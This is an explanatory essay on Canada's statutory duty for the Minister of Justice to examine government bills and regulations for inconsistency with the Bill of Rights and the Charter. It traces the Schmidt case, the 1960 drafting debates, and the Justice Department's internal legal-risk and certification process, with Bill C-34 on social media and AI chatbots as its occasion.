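# Canada's duty to vet bills and regulations for rights, and whether it would work for AI law

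## What section 3 requires, and the laws around it

The Canadian Bill of Rights, a federal statute of August 1960, lists rights including freedom of speech, freedom of religion and equality before the law, and protects them in federal law. Most of it concerns how courts should read other statutes, but section 3 places a duty on the Minister of Justice. The Minister must examine every bill that a government minister introduces in the House of Commons, the elected chamber of Parliament, for inconsistencies with the listed rights, and must report any to the House. The same duty covers regulations, the detailed rules that cabinet, individual ministers or agencies make under powers that a statute gives them.

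The section 3 review consists of that examination and any report that follows. The Minister cannot use the review to block a bill, and a report of inconsistency does not invalidate one. Members of Parliament can read the report and still pass the bill unchanged.

The question arises for AI law now because of Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which the Government of Canada (2026) introduced in June to make social media services and AI chatbots responsible for preventing harm. The bill was still before a House committee in early December, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Law professor Michael Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) reports that the bill leaves dozens of key issues to future regulations, so the rules for vetting both bills and regulations matter to it.

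### Who examines, and which bills

Canada's prime minister picks ministers, mostly from the elected members of the governing party. Together they form the cabinet, which decides what legislation the government will propose. A bill that a minister introduces is a government bill. Other members can also introduce bills, but section 3 does not cover those bills, although the version Parliament enacted in 1960 covered every bill in the House. The section also does not provide for a second examination after a committee rewrites a bill.

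The Minister of Justice, who examines the bills, is automatically also Attorney General of Canada under the *Department of Justice Act* (1985). The Minister advises the government on the law, and the Attorney General runs all litigation for or against it. The same person therefore oversees the legal advice on a bill, decides whether to tell the House that the bill is inconsistent with protected rights, and is in charge of defending it if somebody later sues. That person also sits in the cabinet that approved the bill and can lose the job at any time, since the Act sets no fixed term.

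### The wording

Most of the judicial interpretation of section 3 comes from one lawsuit. Edgar Schmidt, a former legislative drafter in the Department of Justice, argued that the department was misapplying the duty. He lost in the Federal Court in *Schmidt v. Attorney General of Canada* (2016) and again in the Federal Court of Appeal in *Schmidt v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2018). The dispute was over the threshold for reporting, but to settle it the judges had to go through the section almost word by word.

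As it now stands, the *Canadian Bill of Rights* (1960) requires the Minister of Justice to examine bills, and cabinet has set out the steps in the *Canadian Bill of Rights Examination Regulations*. The Clerk of the House of Commons, its chief official, sends the Minister two copies of the bill. The Minister examines it straight away, and the Deputy Minister, the civil servant who runs the department, signs a certificate for each copy. One copy goes back to the Clerk of the House and the other to the Clerk of the Privy Council, the civil servant who heads the cabinet's own department. Under the regulations, the examination starts only once the bill is in the House, but in practice, as the Federal Court described it, departmental lawyers check the draft beforehand. The certificate confirms that the examination was done but includes no reasons or account of what the examiners looked at.

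The purpose of examining is to "ascertain whether" any provision is inconsistent. Using dictionaries, the trial judge took "ascertain" to mean finding something out with certainty, and the appeal judges took it to mean finding it out "as a definite fact". The French wording also mattered because the English and French versions of a federal statute have equal authority. The French verb is *rechercher* (to search for) in the Bill of Rights and *vérifier* (to check) in the later Charter provision. The judges thought the three verbs were close enough to share a meaning, which is to look into the matter and reach a conclusion.

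The courts also read section 3's present tense strictly. The Minister considers whether a provision is inconsistent on the day of the examination, not whether a court might find it so years later. The Federal Court pointed to *Bedford* and *Carter*, the Supreme Court's rulings on prostitution and assisted dying, as examples of how a law can pass review when enacted and fail decades later.

Most of the difficulty lies in the word "inconsistent." The trial judge treated it as a yes-or-no matter, in which two things are inconsistent if they cannot coexist. Schmidt argued that a bill that is not inconsistent must be consistent, so a Minister who stays silent is vouching for the bill. The Federal Court of Appeal rejected this argument. Parliament could have told the Minister to confirm consistency but did not, and the appeal judges accepted the government's view that a Minister who makes no report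 assures Parliament only that the bill is defensible. Under the resulting credible argument test, no report is due if a credible, good-faith argument for consistency could succeed in court.

Two phrases widen the duty a little. The Minister must look at "any of the provisions", so one inconsistent clause in a bill of two hundred counts. The Minister must also compare them with the "purposes and provisions" of the Bill of Rights, which on its face covers the document's aims as well as its exact terms.

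If there is an inconsistency, the Minister "shall report" it. The Federal Court described the report as a blunt statement that certain provisions are inconsistent, with no obligation to explain why. Under the Examination Regulations, the Minister must put the report in writing and deposit it with the Clerk of the House. The Minister can delegate the certificate but must personally decide whether to report. According to the court, that decision may take in political as well as legal considerations, and no official's opinion binds the Minister. *Relevance*, part of the Department of Justice Canada's evaluation of the newer Charter Statements, describes the parallel Charter duty in similar terms, with a report due only if the review finds an inconsistency and the Minister agrees.

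The report is due "at the first convenient opportunity". The section sets no deadline in days and does not tie the report to a stage of the bill, such as the start of committee study or the final vote. The House does not have to wait for the report. A Minister who held it back until the bill had passed would presumably be in breach, but the wording leaves considerable room for shorter delays.

### The Charter and the Constitution

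The Bill of Rights was the only federal list of this kind until 1982, when Canada adopted the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The two overlap heavily but have different legal force. The Bill of Rights is a statute that Parliament can amend or repeal by an ordinary vote. It directs courts to interpret and apply federal laws so that they do not infringe the listed rights, and it does not apply to provincial laws. The Charter is part of the Constitution, the country's supreme law. It also binds the provinces, Parliament cannot change it alone, and courts can strike down laws that violate it.

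A law can limit a Charter right and still be consistent with the Charter. Section 1 allows reasonable limits if the government can show that they are "demonstrably justified in a free and democratic society". A rule against certain kinds of online speech, for instance, plainly limits freedom of expression, so whoever examines the bill also has to judge whether the limit is justified before any court has heard the government's case. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association, which intervened in Schmidt's case, argued that the government must justify a limit when it writes the law, not only when somebody challenges it, and that Parliament needs information to judge whether it has done so. The courts did not lower the reporting threshold in response. The Bill of Rights has no general limits clause, but some of its rights carry their own qualifiers, such as the ban on "arbitrary" detention.

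Section 33 of the Charter, the notwithstanding clause, also lets Parliament or a provincial legislature declare that a law will operate despite certain Charter guarantees, for up to five years at a time. Quebec used it in 2019 for Bill 21, which bars some public employees from wearing religious symbols. The province invoked the clause before any court had ruled on the law. In *What the Supreme Court got right, and very wrong* (2026), the commentator Emmett Macfarlane took this as an implicit admission that the law was inconsistent with the Charter. On November 27, 2026, the Supreme Court found that pre-emptive use valid (CBA National Magazine, *Supreme Court upholds Quebec's secularism law*, 2026). But the court staff's summary of *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026) lists among the holdings that a court may still declare such a law inconsistent with the Charter.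 A law can therefore remain in force even if a court declares it inconsistent with Charter rights.

The Canadian Bill of Rights has its own override, separate from section 33 of the Charter. A federal statute is exempt from the Bill of Rights only if Parliament expressly declares that the statute operates notwithstanding the Canadian Bill of Rights. On that wording, a federal bill that invoked only section 33 would still be subject to the Bill of Rights.

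### Two later provisions

Parliament extended the review twice. Section 4.1 of the Department of Justice Act, which dates from 1985, repeats the section 3 duty almost word for word, with the Charter in place of the Bill of Rights. The *Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms Examination Regulations* (1985) repeat the procedure, including the two copies and the Deputy Minister's signature. The third provision, section 3 of the *Statutory Instruments Act* (1985), applies to draft regulations, and the Act itself goes back to 1971. The courts call the three provisions the examination provisions.

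| Provision | Examiner | Object | Standard | Recipient of the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill of Rights, section 3 | Minister of Justice | Government bills in the House of Commons; regulations sent for registration, unless already examined as drafts | Inconsistency with the Bill of Rights | House of Commons |
| Department of Justice Act, section 4.1 | Minister of Justice | The same | Inconsistency with the Charter | House of Commons |
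| Statutory Instruments Act, section 3 | Clerk of the Privy Council, consulting the Deputy Minister of Justice | Proposed regulations | Legal authority, no unusual use of the power, rights (both documents), drafting quality | The authority making the regulation |

The Statutory Instruments Act defines a regulation, roughly, as an instrument made under a law-making power from Parliament, or one whose breach carries a penalty, fine or imprisonment under a federal statute. Rules of procedure for courts and tribunals also count.

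The rights test for draft regulations is broader than the test for bills in one respect. A draft must not be inconsistent with the Charter or the Bill of Rights, and it must also not "trespass unduly on existing rights and freedoms", which could rule out an intrusion that breaches neither document. The English text requires the Clerk to examine drafts to "ensure" that they meet these requirements, while the French text only requires the Clerk to examine the listed points. The Federal Court relied on that difference to play down the idea that the Clerk guarantees compliance, and concluded that the duty for regulations is of the same type as the duty for bills.

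When the Deputy Minister thinks a draft regulation has a problem, the Clerk of the Privy Council tells the body that proposed it, which may be a minister, an agency or the cabinet itself, but the House of Commons is not told. Both section 3 of the Bill of Rights and section 4.1 exempt any regulation already examined as a draft, so this process replaces the Minister's report for most regulations.

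None of the three provisions requires a report on the rest of the Constitution. The law professor Wade Wright (2022) criticised section 4.1, and the newer section 4.2 on Charter Statements, for privileging the Charter in this way. For example, the Minister does not have to report to the House on whether a bill falls under Parliament's powers or the provinces'. The department's lawyers do assess this, according to the evidence in Schmidt's case, but as part of their confidential advice to the government.

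### What only the Bill of Rights protects

Section 4.1 does not make the original section 3 entirely redundant, because the Bill of Rights contains some protections that are missing from the Charter or worded more narrowly there.

Property shows the difference between the Bill of Rights and the Charter most clearly. Section 1(a) of the Bill of Rights protects the individual's life, liberty, security of the person and "enjoyment of property", and forbids taking any of them away "except by due process of law". Section 7 of the Charter, the corresponding provision, protects the first three but not property. A bill that let officials confiscate a person's equipment without any process would raise a property question under section 3 but not under section 4.1. The protection belongs to "the individual", however, a term that fits a company poorly, and it allows the government to take property with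 due process.

The Bill of Rights guarantees a fair hearing in more situations than the Charter does. Section 2(e) of the Bill protects a person's right to a fair hearing, in line with the principles of fundamental justice, whenever that person's "rights and obligations" are being determined, even if there is no criminal charge. The Charter gives a fair hearing to people charged with an offence, and applies the principles of fundamental justice where life, liberty or security of the person is at stake. Much of a regulator's work is making decisions like cancelling a licence or imposing a civil penalty, which may well fall outside both of these Charter protections.

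The less well-known section 2(d) bars federal law from authorising a court, board or commission to compel a person's evidence while denying them a lawyer, protection against self-incrimination or other constitutional safeguards. The Charter ties its right to a lawyer to arrest or detention, so a witness summoned for questioning by an investigating agency may have a firmer claim under the Bill of Rights. The Minister must also check government bills against section 2(d), and the Clerk of the Privy Council must check draft regulations.

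## Why Parliament chose a duty to report

During the Second World War, the Canadian cabinet used the War Measures Act to remove almost 23,000 people of Japanese descent from their homes, mainly on the Pacific coast, and to auction their property. Three-quarters of them were citizens. John Diefenbaker, who became prime minister in 1957, had opposed both the policy and the fact that ministers made it by order, without debate. According to the Diefenbaker Canada Centre's exhibit *The Canadian Bill of Rights*, he held that only Parliament, not the executive, could make laws that violated civil liberties.

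The statute his government passed in 1960 follows that view closely. It kept the wartime powers, and in the text the Government of Canada reprinted, nothing done under the War Measures Act counted as a breach of the Bill of Rights. But cabinet now had to lay any emergency proclamation before Parliament, where ten members of either House could force a debate and the two Houses together could revoke it. Section 3 likewise leaves the decision on ordinary bills to Parliament.

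The Department of Justice did not expect to find many violations in existing laws. Driedger (2018), a former Deputy Minister, recalled in *The Meaning and Effect of the Canadian Bill of Rights*, first published in 1977, that he had read every federal statute before the government introduced the Bill. He found one clear violation, the Fisheries Act's rules on seizure and forfeiture, and had doubts about two or three other statutes. If his count was right, a clause repealing old laws would have achieved very little, and the main task was to catch new violations. But his count of clear violations may have been too low, because it did not include the Indian Act's offence of being drunk off a reserve, which the Supreme Court later declared inoperative in *Drybones* because it discriminated by race.

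### From "ensure" to "ascertain"

An early confidential draft would have given the Minister of Justice more power than section 3 does. That draft, the House of Commons of Canada's *Act for the Recognition and Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* (1958), required the Minister to examine every bill and draft regulation and "take such steps as appear to him to be necessary" to ensure that the Bill of Rights was fully carried out. Read broadly, this wording could have let the Minister hold a bill back.

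The government introduced Bill C-60, its first public version of the Bill of Rights, in September 1958. As quoted by the Federal Court, it required the Minister to examine bills and regulations to "ensure" that the purposes and provisions of the Bill of Rights were fully carried out. Bill C-60 never became law, and when the government tried again with Bill C-79 in the summer of 1960, it replaced "ensure" with "ascertain". Neither bill required the Minister to report anything to the House.

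Davie Fulton, the Minister of Justice, explained the new verb to a special committee of the House that July. He reasoned that a Minister who had to ensure that bills complied would need a say over what other people could introduce. Fulton did not want to give one minister "dictatorial powers" over the rest of cabinet, which introduced the government's bills. For bills from other members of Parliament, a member of the government would be deciding what the opposition could put before the House. The government therefore chose a duty that the Minister could carry out alone, which was to find out whether a bill was inconsistent.

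Fulton worried much more about private members' bills, which come from members outside cabinet, than about government bills. Government bills go through cabinet, where he presumed that colleagues would accept the Justice Minister's view of a bill anyway.

The first step of Fulton's argument is questionable, because a law can tell someone to ensure a result without giving that person a veto. In 1971, Parliament told the Clerk of the Privy Council to "ensure" that draft regulations respect rights but gave the Clerk only a power to advise. Still, the Federal Court's weak reading of "ensure" partly supports Fulton.

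Nobody explicitly asked for a veto in the exchanges the court quotes, but there is a case for one. If the Minister can only give an opinion, a majority of the House has to care about it for it to have any effect, and the government that wrote the bill often controls that majority. Once the bill passes, a court usually won't review it unless somebody sues.

A veto held by the Minister would probably have constrained opposition members more than the cabinet, because a determined prime minister could overcome it by replacing the Minister and opposition members could not. That is hard to reconcile with Diefenbaker's complaint about executive power.

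In a separate objection, the committee's chairman said he did not see how a Minister could ensure anything without an opinion from the Supreme Court. This objection is about what a Minister can know, so giving the Minister more power would not answer it. A veto could also make mistakes harder to correct, because if the Minister wrongly blocked a bill, there would be no law to test in court.

### "No teeth"

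Two members, Martin and Batten, thought the weaker verb left the clause with very little substance. Martin told the committee that the Toronto bar also wanted stronger wording. He complained that the clause had no sanction. The Minister would find out whether a bill infringed rights, "and that is the end of it". He also complained that the clause added nothing, since a Minister of Justice already had this responsibility by implication.

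Fulton's evidence gives some support to Martin's second complaint. He told the committee that the department already checked government bills and regulations against existing statutes and the constitution, and he called the new work an extension of that function. But putting the duty in a statute mattered in the long run, because Edgar Schmidt could not otherwise have sued over how the department examined bills.

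Maxwell Cohen, a legal scholar, saw little difference between "ensure" and "ascertain", because the courts would have to enforce the Bill of Rights either way. He cared more about who would do the examining, and asked the government for a civil rights section in the Department of Justice that could build expertise in drafting and supervision. The Canadian Jewish Congress made a similar request, according to the JTA news agency report *Canadian Parliamentary Body Considers Jewish Proposals on Rights*. Fulton accepted that the department might need more staff but would not commit to a special bureau. The department set up its Human Rights Law Section in 1982, the year of the Charter.

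David Mundell, another legal scholar, gave the main reply to Martin. He asked what powers anyone could give the Minister to make the clause effective, since the Minister could not block a bill in the House. He thought the clause was meant only to guarantee a review, and that what the Minister did with the result would "rest on the conscience of the minister". In his view, the Minister had to form an opinion, but that opinion should not bind Parliament.

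Mundell's argument about the veto is more convincing than the argument for relying on a Minister's conscience. If a Minister finds a violation and says nothing, the House sees the same thing it would see if the bill had no violation, so members cannot tell a careful Minister from a negligent one. Another member, Browne, had suggested the modest remedy of requiring a Minister who found something wrong to tell the House, but Mundell left that to conscience as well.

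### The report

Fulton did what the members wanted and proposed an amendment requiring the Minister to report to Parliament whenever, in the Minister's own opinion, a bill or regulation infringed the Bill of Rights. On August 1, 1960, he told the House that he had always thought a duty to report was implied and had expected cabinet to set out the method in regulations, so he had no objection to putting the duty in the Act. The Bill of Rights became law nine days later.

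In July, however, Fulton had described a broader role for the Minister. He thought it almost certain that somebody would ask the Minister, early in the debate on any government bill, whether he had examined it and whether it conformed to the Bill of Rights. The natural time to ask was second reading, when the House debates a bill's principle, though Fulton could imagine a practice developing where the Minister gave a formal opinion at first reading. When Batten asked whether he would advise the House "whether or not" a bill was in accordance with the Bill of Rights, Fulton said yes.

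The enacted clause requires the Minister to report only when a bill is inconsistent with the protected rights. Members can ask about other bills, but section 3 does not oblige the Minister to answer. The amendment dealt with Martin's complaint that nothing followed from the examination, but it did not guarantee members the opinion on every bill that Fulton had expected to give. No one discussed how sure the Minister had to be before reporting, and the courts had to settle that in Schmidt's case.

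### When cabinet overrules its Justice Minister

A member named Badanai asked Fulton what would happen if cabinet rejected the Minister's advice. Fulton cited collective responsibility, the convention that ministers decide together and then all stand behind the decision. He said the Minister would have to resign unless he concluded that his colleagues were right or that the circumstances required him to go along with them.

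Fulton gave that answer before the committee added the duty to report, and that duty changes a Minister's choices. A Minister whose colleagues persuade him that a bill is consistent still has nothing to report. But a Minister who still believes the bill is inconsistent, and goes along for the sake of unity, now breaks the law by staying silent. Reporting against a bill that his cabinet has approved is also very hard to reconcile with collective responsibility, which is presumably why the Federal Court described resignation as the ultimate result of the duty.

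Driedger thought it would be enough that the Minister of Justice could threaten to resign over a bill or report against it. He wrote that no government could accept the political damage of either, so if a dispute reached cabinet, ministers would delete the provision or openly override the Bill of Rights. He knew the system from the inside, but he was also defending it, and said he would write the Bill almost exactly the same way again. The threat also depends on the Minister's colleagues believing it.

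The Federal Court was more doubtful in 2016. The Canada Evidence Act keeps cabinet discussions and draft legislation confidential for twenty years, so a Minister who resigned over a bill probably could not say why. The next Minister might take a different view and let the same bill go forward without a report. The court accepted that the threat of resignation could still persuade cabinet colleagues, and that politics might allow some limited public debate, but it did not expect a full debate about rights.

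Secrecy weakens resignation more than it weakens the report. A bill's text is public once the government introduces it, so a Minister can identify an inconsistent clause without revealing what colleagues said about it in private. But only the sitting Minister can make the report, so a Minister who resigns in protest gives up the one formal means that section 3 provides for telling the House. If the aim is to inform Parliament, staying and reporting would do more good than resigning, at least until the prime minister acted.

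Fulton's other answer was the notwithstanding declaration, which the confidential draft of 1958 had not included. He said that if cabinet wanted to go ahead despite the Minister's advice, it would have to put that declaration in the bill, so everyone would know what Parliament was voting on.

Batten did not think this gave the Bill of Rights any "teeth", since a government could get around it every time by using the word "notwithstanding". Fulton answered that it could do so only if Parliament agreed. A majority government can often get that agreement easily, so Batten was right that the declaration is a weak legal barrier. Its effect is mostly political, because members have to vote for an open override and then answer for it to voters. Driedger later suggested that the declaration should have no effect if more than a third of the House opposed it.

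Both of Fulton's outcomes also require someone in government to admit a conflict. Ministers who have convinced themselves that a bill is consistent have no reason to resign or to include a declaration.

### The changes of 1970–72 and 1985

Parliament first amended section 3 when it passed the Statutory Instruments Act. The original section required the Minister to examine draft regulations. Under the amendment, the Minister instead examined the finished regulation when it went to the Clerk of the Privy Council for registration. In the French text, the verb changed from *constater* (to establish) to *rechercher*. The duty to examine bills did not change.

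The change followed a committee's complaint about how the department handled regulations. Officials kept working through new drafts until an inconsistency was gone, instead of reporting it to Parliament. The committee objected only to the burden this placed on the department. John Turner, then Minister of Justice, confirmed in February 1971 that the Deputy Minister would send back a bad draft and certify it only after the other department had fixed it. Officials were therefore using something close to a veto over draft regulations, although Fulton had refused to give the Minister one over bills.

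The 1985 amendments mainly added the Charter to the review. They also let one examination of a draft regulation count for both the Charter and the Bill of Rights. Martin Low, a lawyer in the Department of Justice, told a Senate committee that staff had been examining regulations at least twice, sometimes three times, for essentially the same purpose.

The old argument over verbs briefly came back when John Crosbie, the Minister of Justice, told the House that the Minister examined bills "to ensure" that they were consistent with rights. The text still used "ascertain", and the Federal Court later gave the text priority. The department was also revising older statutes at the time, using a more cautious rule that Parliament did not write into section 3. Low explained that the department would consider amending a provision if the risk of inconsistency was high enough, even when its lawyers could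 not say for certain that the provision breached the Charter. The aim was to spare people the cost of taking a case to the Supreme Court.

The 1985 amendments also took private members' bills out of the review, so the House lost the advice that review had provided. Fulton had said this advice was the main purpose of examining those bills, since they did not go through cabinet. Parliament kept the weaker verb, "ascertain", even though the change removed Fulton's best reason for choosing it. A duty to "ensure" would now have given the Minister power only over government bills, and Fulton had expected cabinet to accept the Minister's view on those anyway.

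## How a bill is examined before it reaches the House

Government lawyers do nearly all of the examining before a bill reaches the House of Commons, working confidentially with the department that wants the law. The fullest public account of this process is in the Federal Court's *Judgment and Reasons* (2016) in Schmidt's case. The judge based it on facts both sides accepted and the sworn evidence of six witnesses, five of them current or former Department of Justice staff. The government had removed privileged material from the evidence, so he had no real examples to check the account against.

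The stages run roughly in this order, although officials often go back and forth between them.

| Stage | What goes in | Who decides | What comes out | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy proposal | A minister's idea and a legal risk assessment | Sponsoring department | Outline of the bill | Officials and ministers involved |
| Rights advice | Possible rights problems | Sponsoring department | Opinion from the Human Rights Law Section | The same people |
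| Cabinet | Memorandum from the sponsoring minister | Cabinet | Approval, changes or refusal | Ministers and their officials |
| Drafting | Instructions that cabinet approved | Drafters and sponsoring department | Draft bill | Officials; the draft is secret |
| Certification | Drafter's memo on rights | Chief Legislative Counsel | Confirmation of the examination | Parliament, but without the reasons |
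| Tabling | Final draft | Government House Leader | Bill before the House | Everyone |
| Reporting | The bill and any advice on it | Minister of Justice | Inconsistency report or silence | Everyone, if there is a report |

### How lawyers score legal risk

A bill usually starts with a minister's goal. The minister's department becomes a client of the Department of Justice, which the court compared to a law firm. Justice lawyers work with each department through a legal services unit, which helps turn a policy into an outline of a bill. The lawyers look for legal problems of every kind and rate them under a system called legal risk management.

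The rating combines the chance that the government would lose in court with how much the loss would affect the government. In the Department of Justice Canada's *Legal Risk Management in the Department of Justice*, an evaluation from the late 2000s, the grid had nine levels:

| Effect on the government | Under 30% chance of losing | 30–70% | Over 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 7 | 8 | 9 |
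| Moderate | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Minor | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Levels 7 to 9 counted as high risk, and lawyers were supposed to report them to senior management. The effect on the government mattered more than the chance of failing in court. A measure with an 80% chance of failing and a moderate effect got a 6, while one with a 20% chance of failing and a significant effect got a 7.

The Legislative Services Branch, whose lawyers draft the bills, instead treated levels 6, 8 and 9 as high risk. Two groups of lawyers in the same department could therefore agree on the odds and the effect but disagree about whether a measure was high risk. In 2007 the Auditor General, who audits the federal government for Parliament, had asked the department to make its assessments more consistent and to reconsider how it treated level 6 files.

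According to the evidence in Schmidt's case, lawyers consider the administrative, financial, legal and reputational consequences for government operations, but not the risk to the public or to the state as a whole. The criteria in the older evaluation were somewhat wider and included the national interest and public confidence in the courts.

The system focuses on the government because of how it began. The department and the Treasury Board Secretariat, which oversees how the government is managed, launched it in 1999 because lawsuits involving the government were becoming more numerous, expensive and complex. The Department of Justice Canada defined its purpose as reducing legal problems that undermine the government's "ability to meet its objectives". That is a reasonable goal for a law firm serving its client, but it makes the score a poor measure of how badly a bill treats people. A clause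 that probably violates the rights of a few hundred people, and that the department could easily do without, might get only a 3.

The score also does not determine whether the Minister has to report a bill. The top band starts at 70%, so it includes both bills that will probably fail and bills that no credible argument supports. On the government's reading, the Minister has to report only the second kind. Laurie Wright, the official responsible for the Human Rights Law Section, told a House committee in February 2016 that the Department of Justice Canada did not use fixed percentages to decide this.

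Once the lawyers have rated a measure, they suggest ways to reduce the risk, and the client department decides what to do about it. A department with a high tolerance for risk can go ahead even if its own lawyers expect to lose a court challenge.

If the legal services unit finds a possible conflict with protected rights, it consults the Human Rights Law Section. Its specialists advise on whether the measure infringes a right and how likely the government is to defend it successfully. In the process the court described, this early advice depended on a generalist lawyer noticing the problem, although drafters could also consult the section later.

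### "Briefing up"

When lawyers in the legal services unit consider a measure completely unacceptable or illegal, they decline to rate it and advise the client against it. If the client wants to carry on, the unit's policy is to "brief up", which means taking the problem to senior management. Senior Justice officials then discuss it with senior officials in the client department. The lawyers do this as part of their duty as counsel, outside the risk rating system.

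Wright described a similar process to the committee. Lawyers took their concerns to senior management, and these could include problems serious enough to require a report to the House. If the discussions did not change the proposal, lawyers from the Human Rights Law Section helped brief senior officials so that cabinet would know about the advice. The Minister of Justice could then raise the problem directly with cabinet colleagues.

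Briefing up does not give the lawyers a veto. The client department can keep developing the policy, and it is then up to cabinet to stop it. But briefing up passes the problem from officials who may be committed to the project to their superiors, who will find it harder to claim later that nobody warned them.

But it also means the measures lawyers object to most strongly have no risk level, so a count of high-risk files could miss them. Evidence that briefing up regularly stopped indefensible measures would be some of the best evidence that the examination works, but the Federal Court had no examples to judge by.

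### Cabinet and drafting

The sponsoring minister presents the proposal in a Memorandum to Cabinet, which covers the arguments for and against the policy, the cost, the legal problems and how the department has dealt with them. Cabinet therefore gets its written account of the legal risk from the minister who wants the bill. The Minister of Justice also attends and can correct that account, but may have to argue against a colleague to do so.

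Under the Privy Council Office's *Guide to Making Federal Acts and Regulations*, drafters are not supposed to put a power to make regulations that would substantially affect personal rights and liberties in a bill unless the memorandum includes a specific request for that power, with reasons. The same rule applies to powers to settle important matters of policy through regulations.

If cabinet approves, at least two drafters write the bill, one in English and one in French. They send drafts to the sponsoring department, meet its officials and revise the text. They can also consult the Human Rights Law Section. A change that affects the policy has to go back to cabinet. Officials classify the drafts as secret and cannot show them to anyone outside the public service without cabinet's permission.

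Tax bills follow a different process, according to the Department of Justice Canada's *Evaluation of Legislative Services* (2023). Department of Finance staff draft them with lawyers from the department's legal services unit. They can normally start on the finance minister's instructions, without a cabinet decision, so other ministers may have less chance to object before the bill is drafted.

Lawyers can probably do the most good with the least trouble during drafting, when they can narrow a search power or add a right of appeal before any minister has defended the clause in public. The Federal Court thought that repeated revisions during drafting removed inconsistencies, and relied heavily on the testimony of William Pentney, then the Deputy Minister of Justice. Pentney knew the process well, but he was describing his own department's work. The judge was more careful at the end of his reasons,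 writing that the department "hypothetically" checks drafts reliably.

### What the certificate leaves out

When the text is final, the drafter writes a memo to the Chief Legislative Counsel, the head of the drafting branch, analysing whether the bill is consistent with protected rights. The Chief Legislative Counsel then certifies that the department has examined the bill properly. Certification is separate from the risk rating, so the Chief Legislative Counsel can still certify a bill if the lawyers have found a serious problem but also a credible argument in its defence.

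More information is lost at this step than at any other. The drafter's memo contains a legal analysis, and the Chief Legislative Counsel can explain the decision to certify, but only to the Minister. Parliament learns only that someone examined the bill. A bill gets the same certificate whether it raised no rights questions or the lawyers argued over it for months.

The formal procedure in the Government of Canada's two sets of Examination Regulations starts only after a minister has introduced the bill. It requires two copies of the bill and a certificate signed by the Deputy Minister, in a form approved by the Minister of Justice. The certificate must cite section 4.1 of the Department of Justice Act under the Charter regulations, and the Bill of Rights itself under the Bill of Rights regulations.

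The Privy Council Office lists certification as a step after a bill is introduced, whereas the witnesses in Schmidt's case placed it before introduction. Most likely, the Chief Legislative Counsel signs off on the finished draft, and the Deputy Minister's signature formally records that work once the bill is in the House. The regulations require the Minister to examine the bill "forthwith", and a long bill would be very hard to examine properly that quickly.

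Before a bill is tabled, the Leader of the Government in the House of Commons checks that the draft matches what cabinet wanted. Once the bill is tabled, the Minister personally decides whether to report. Wright said that the Minister would table any report after first reading, the stage at which the House formally receives the bill.

### Amendments

The certificate covers the bill as the government introduced it, but committees and both Houses can amend it afterwards. Pentney testified that the department had never recertified a bill after it was amended. He said its lawyers still considered whether proposed amendments would create an inconsistency, and that some amendments had come close to doing so.

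Some checking therefore continues, but the House gets no new certificate. The checking may also depend on who proposes the amendment. Justice lawyers review amendments that cabinet wants, and officials can answer a committee's questions about others. But according to the department's 2023 account, the drafting branch worked in Parliament only on the government's own amendments and any legislative text needed for messages between the two Houses. An amendment from an opposition member could become law without the review that the original clauses received.

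The Department of Justice Canada took the position in its *Evaluation of Charter Statements* (2024) that amendments proposed by Parliament are Parliament's responsibility, and that members can ask Parliament's own law clerks about their effects. That division of labour is fair for changes the government opposes, but it is harder to defend when the government supports an amendment and uses its votes to pass it. If the department kept to its past practice, any amendments the committee makes to Bill C-34 would go to the House without a new certificate.

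### Why the advice stays secret

Solicitor-client privilege keeps the lawyers' advice confidential between them and their client, the government. Members of Parliament therefore have no right to see it, even though they vote on the bill. Since 2019 the Minister has had to table a Charter Statement on every government bill, but the statement does not include the legal advice or a risk rating.

Even the Federal Court saw only part of the department's general guidance. The two sides chose five internal documents as enough to show which standard the lawyers applied, and the court received 44 of the documents' 112 pages. It received only one document in full, a three-page description of the certification process. The judge had 14 pages of a 55-page guide called *In Our Opinion*.

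There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. Lawyers who expect their opinions to become public may write less frankly, or put less in writing. The court also warned that an inconsistency report would give "ample ammunition" to anyone challenging the law. A leaked or published legal opinion would presumably give them more.

But secrecy also hides the alternatives that the government rejected. A limit on a right is harder to justify if a less intrusive measure would have worked. The drafters may have proposed one, and the sponsoring department may have turned it down because of cost or convenience. Members who see only the finished bill cannot ask about it.

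The Canadian Civil Liberties Association argued in its *Memorandum of Fact and Law of the Interveners* (2016), filed on appeal, that Parliament also needs information when deciding whether to use the notwithstanding clause. It thought the Minister's opinion might be the most useful available, since the Minister's department would have to defend the law in court.

The Federal Court answered that Parliament can get its own advice from its lawyers, the Library of Parliament and expert witnesses. The Federal Court of Appeal agreed that advising Parliament is not part of the Minister's job. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association accepted that Parliament had these sources but argued that they were irrelevant because the law expressly requires the Minister to report.

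The court's answer is good enough for problems visible in a bill's text, because Parliament's lawyers can read a bill as well as the government's can. It is weaker where the justification depends on evidence or options that only the sponsoring department has seen. Requiring reports on more bills would not fully solve this, because a report does not have to include reasons.

### Changes since 2016

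The main stages have stayed the same, but the Department of Justice Canada has reassigned some of the work. In 2017–18 it eliminated the separate post of Chief Legislative Counsel and gave the responsibilities to an official who is also Deputy Assistant Deputy Minister. It reported in 2024 that drafters now tell the Human Rights Law Section about every new bill so that the section can prepare a Charter Statement. This should help, because previously the section might not hear about a bill unless another lawyer spotted a problem. But drafters give this notice when drafting begins, and by then cabinet has often settled the policy.

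In 2023, the Department of Justice Canada found that drafters were also facing shorter deadlines, sometimes with incomplete instructions, and had to carry out some steps at the same time instead of one after another. When time is short, they can start before cabinet has approved the proposal. The drafting branch grew from the equivalent of 154 full-time staff in 2017–18 to 212 in 2021–22, but new drafters need long on-the-job training. The Human Rights Law Section received no extra money for Charter Statements and had to take staff time from its other work.

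Client departments remained very satisfied with the drafting service, but this is weak evidence about the rights review, because a department that wants a bill quickly may be happy with a light examination. In 2024, the Department of Justice still described the Charter examination as purely internal and privileged, and cabinet has not amended the Examination Regulations since 1986.

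## When an inconsistency must be reported

Once a government bill is in the House, the Minister of Justice must decide whether to report any clause as inconsistent with protected rights. Lawyers often disagree about whether a clause is inconsistent, and a court may not settle the matter for years. Section 3 does not specify how certain the Minister must be before reporting.

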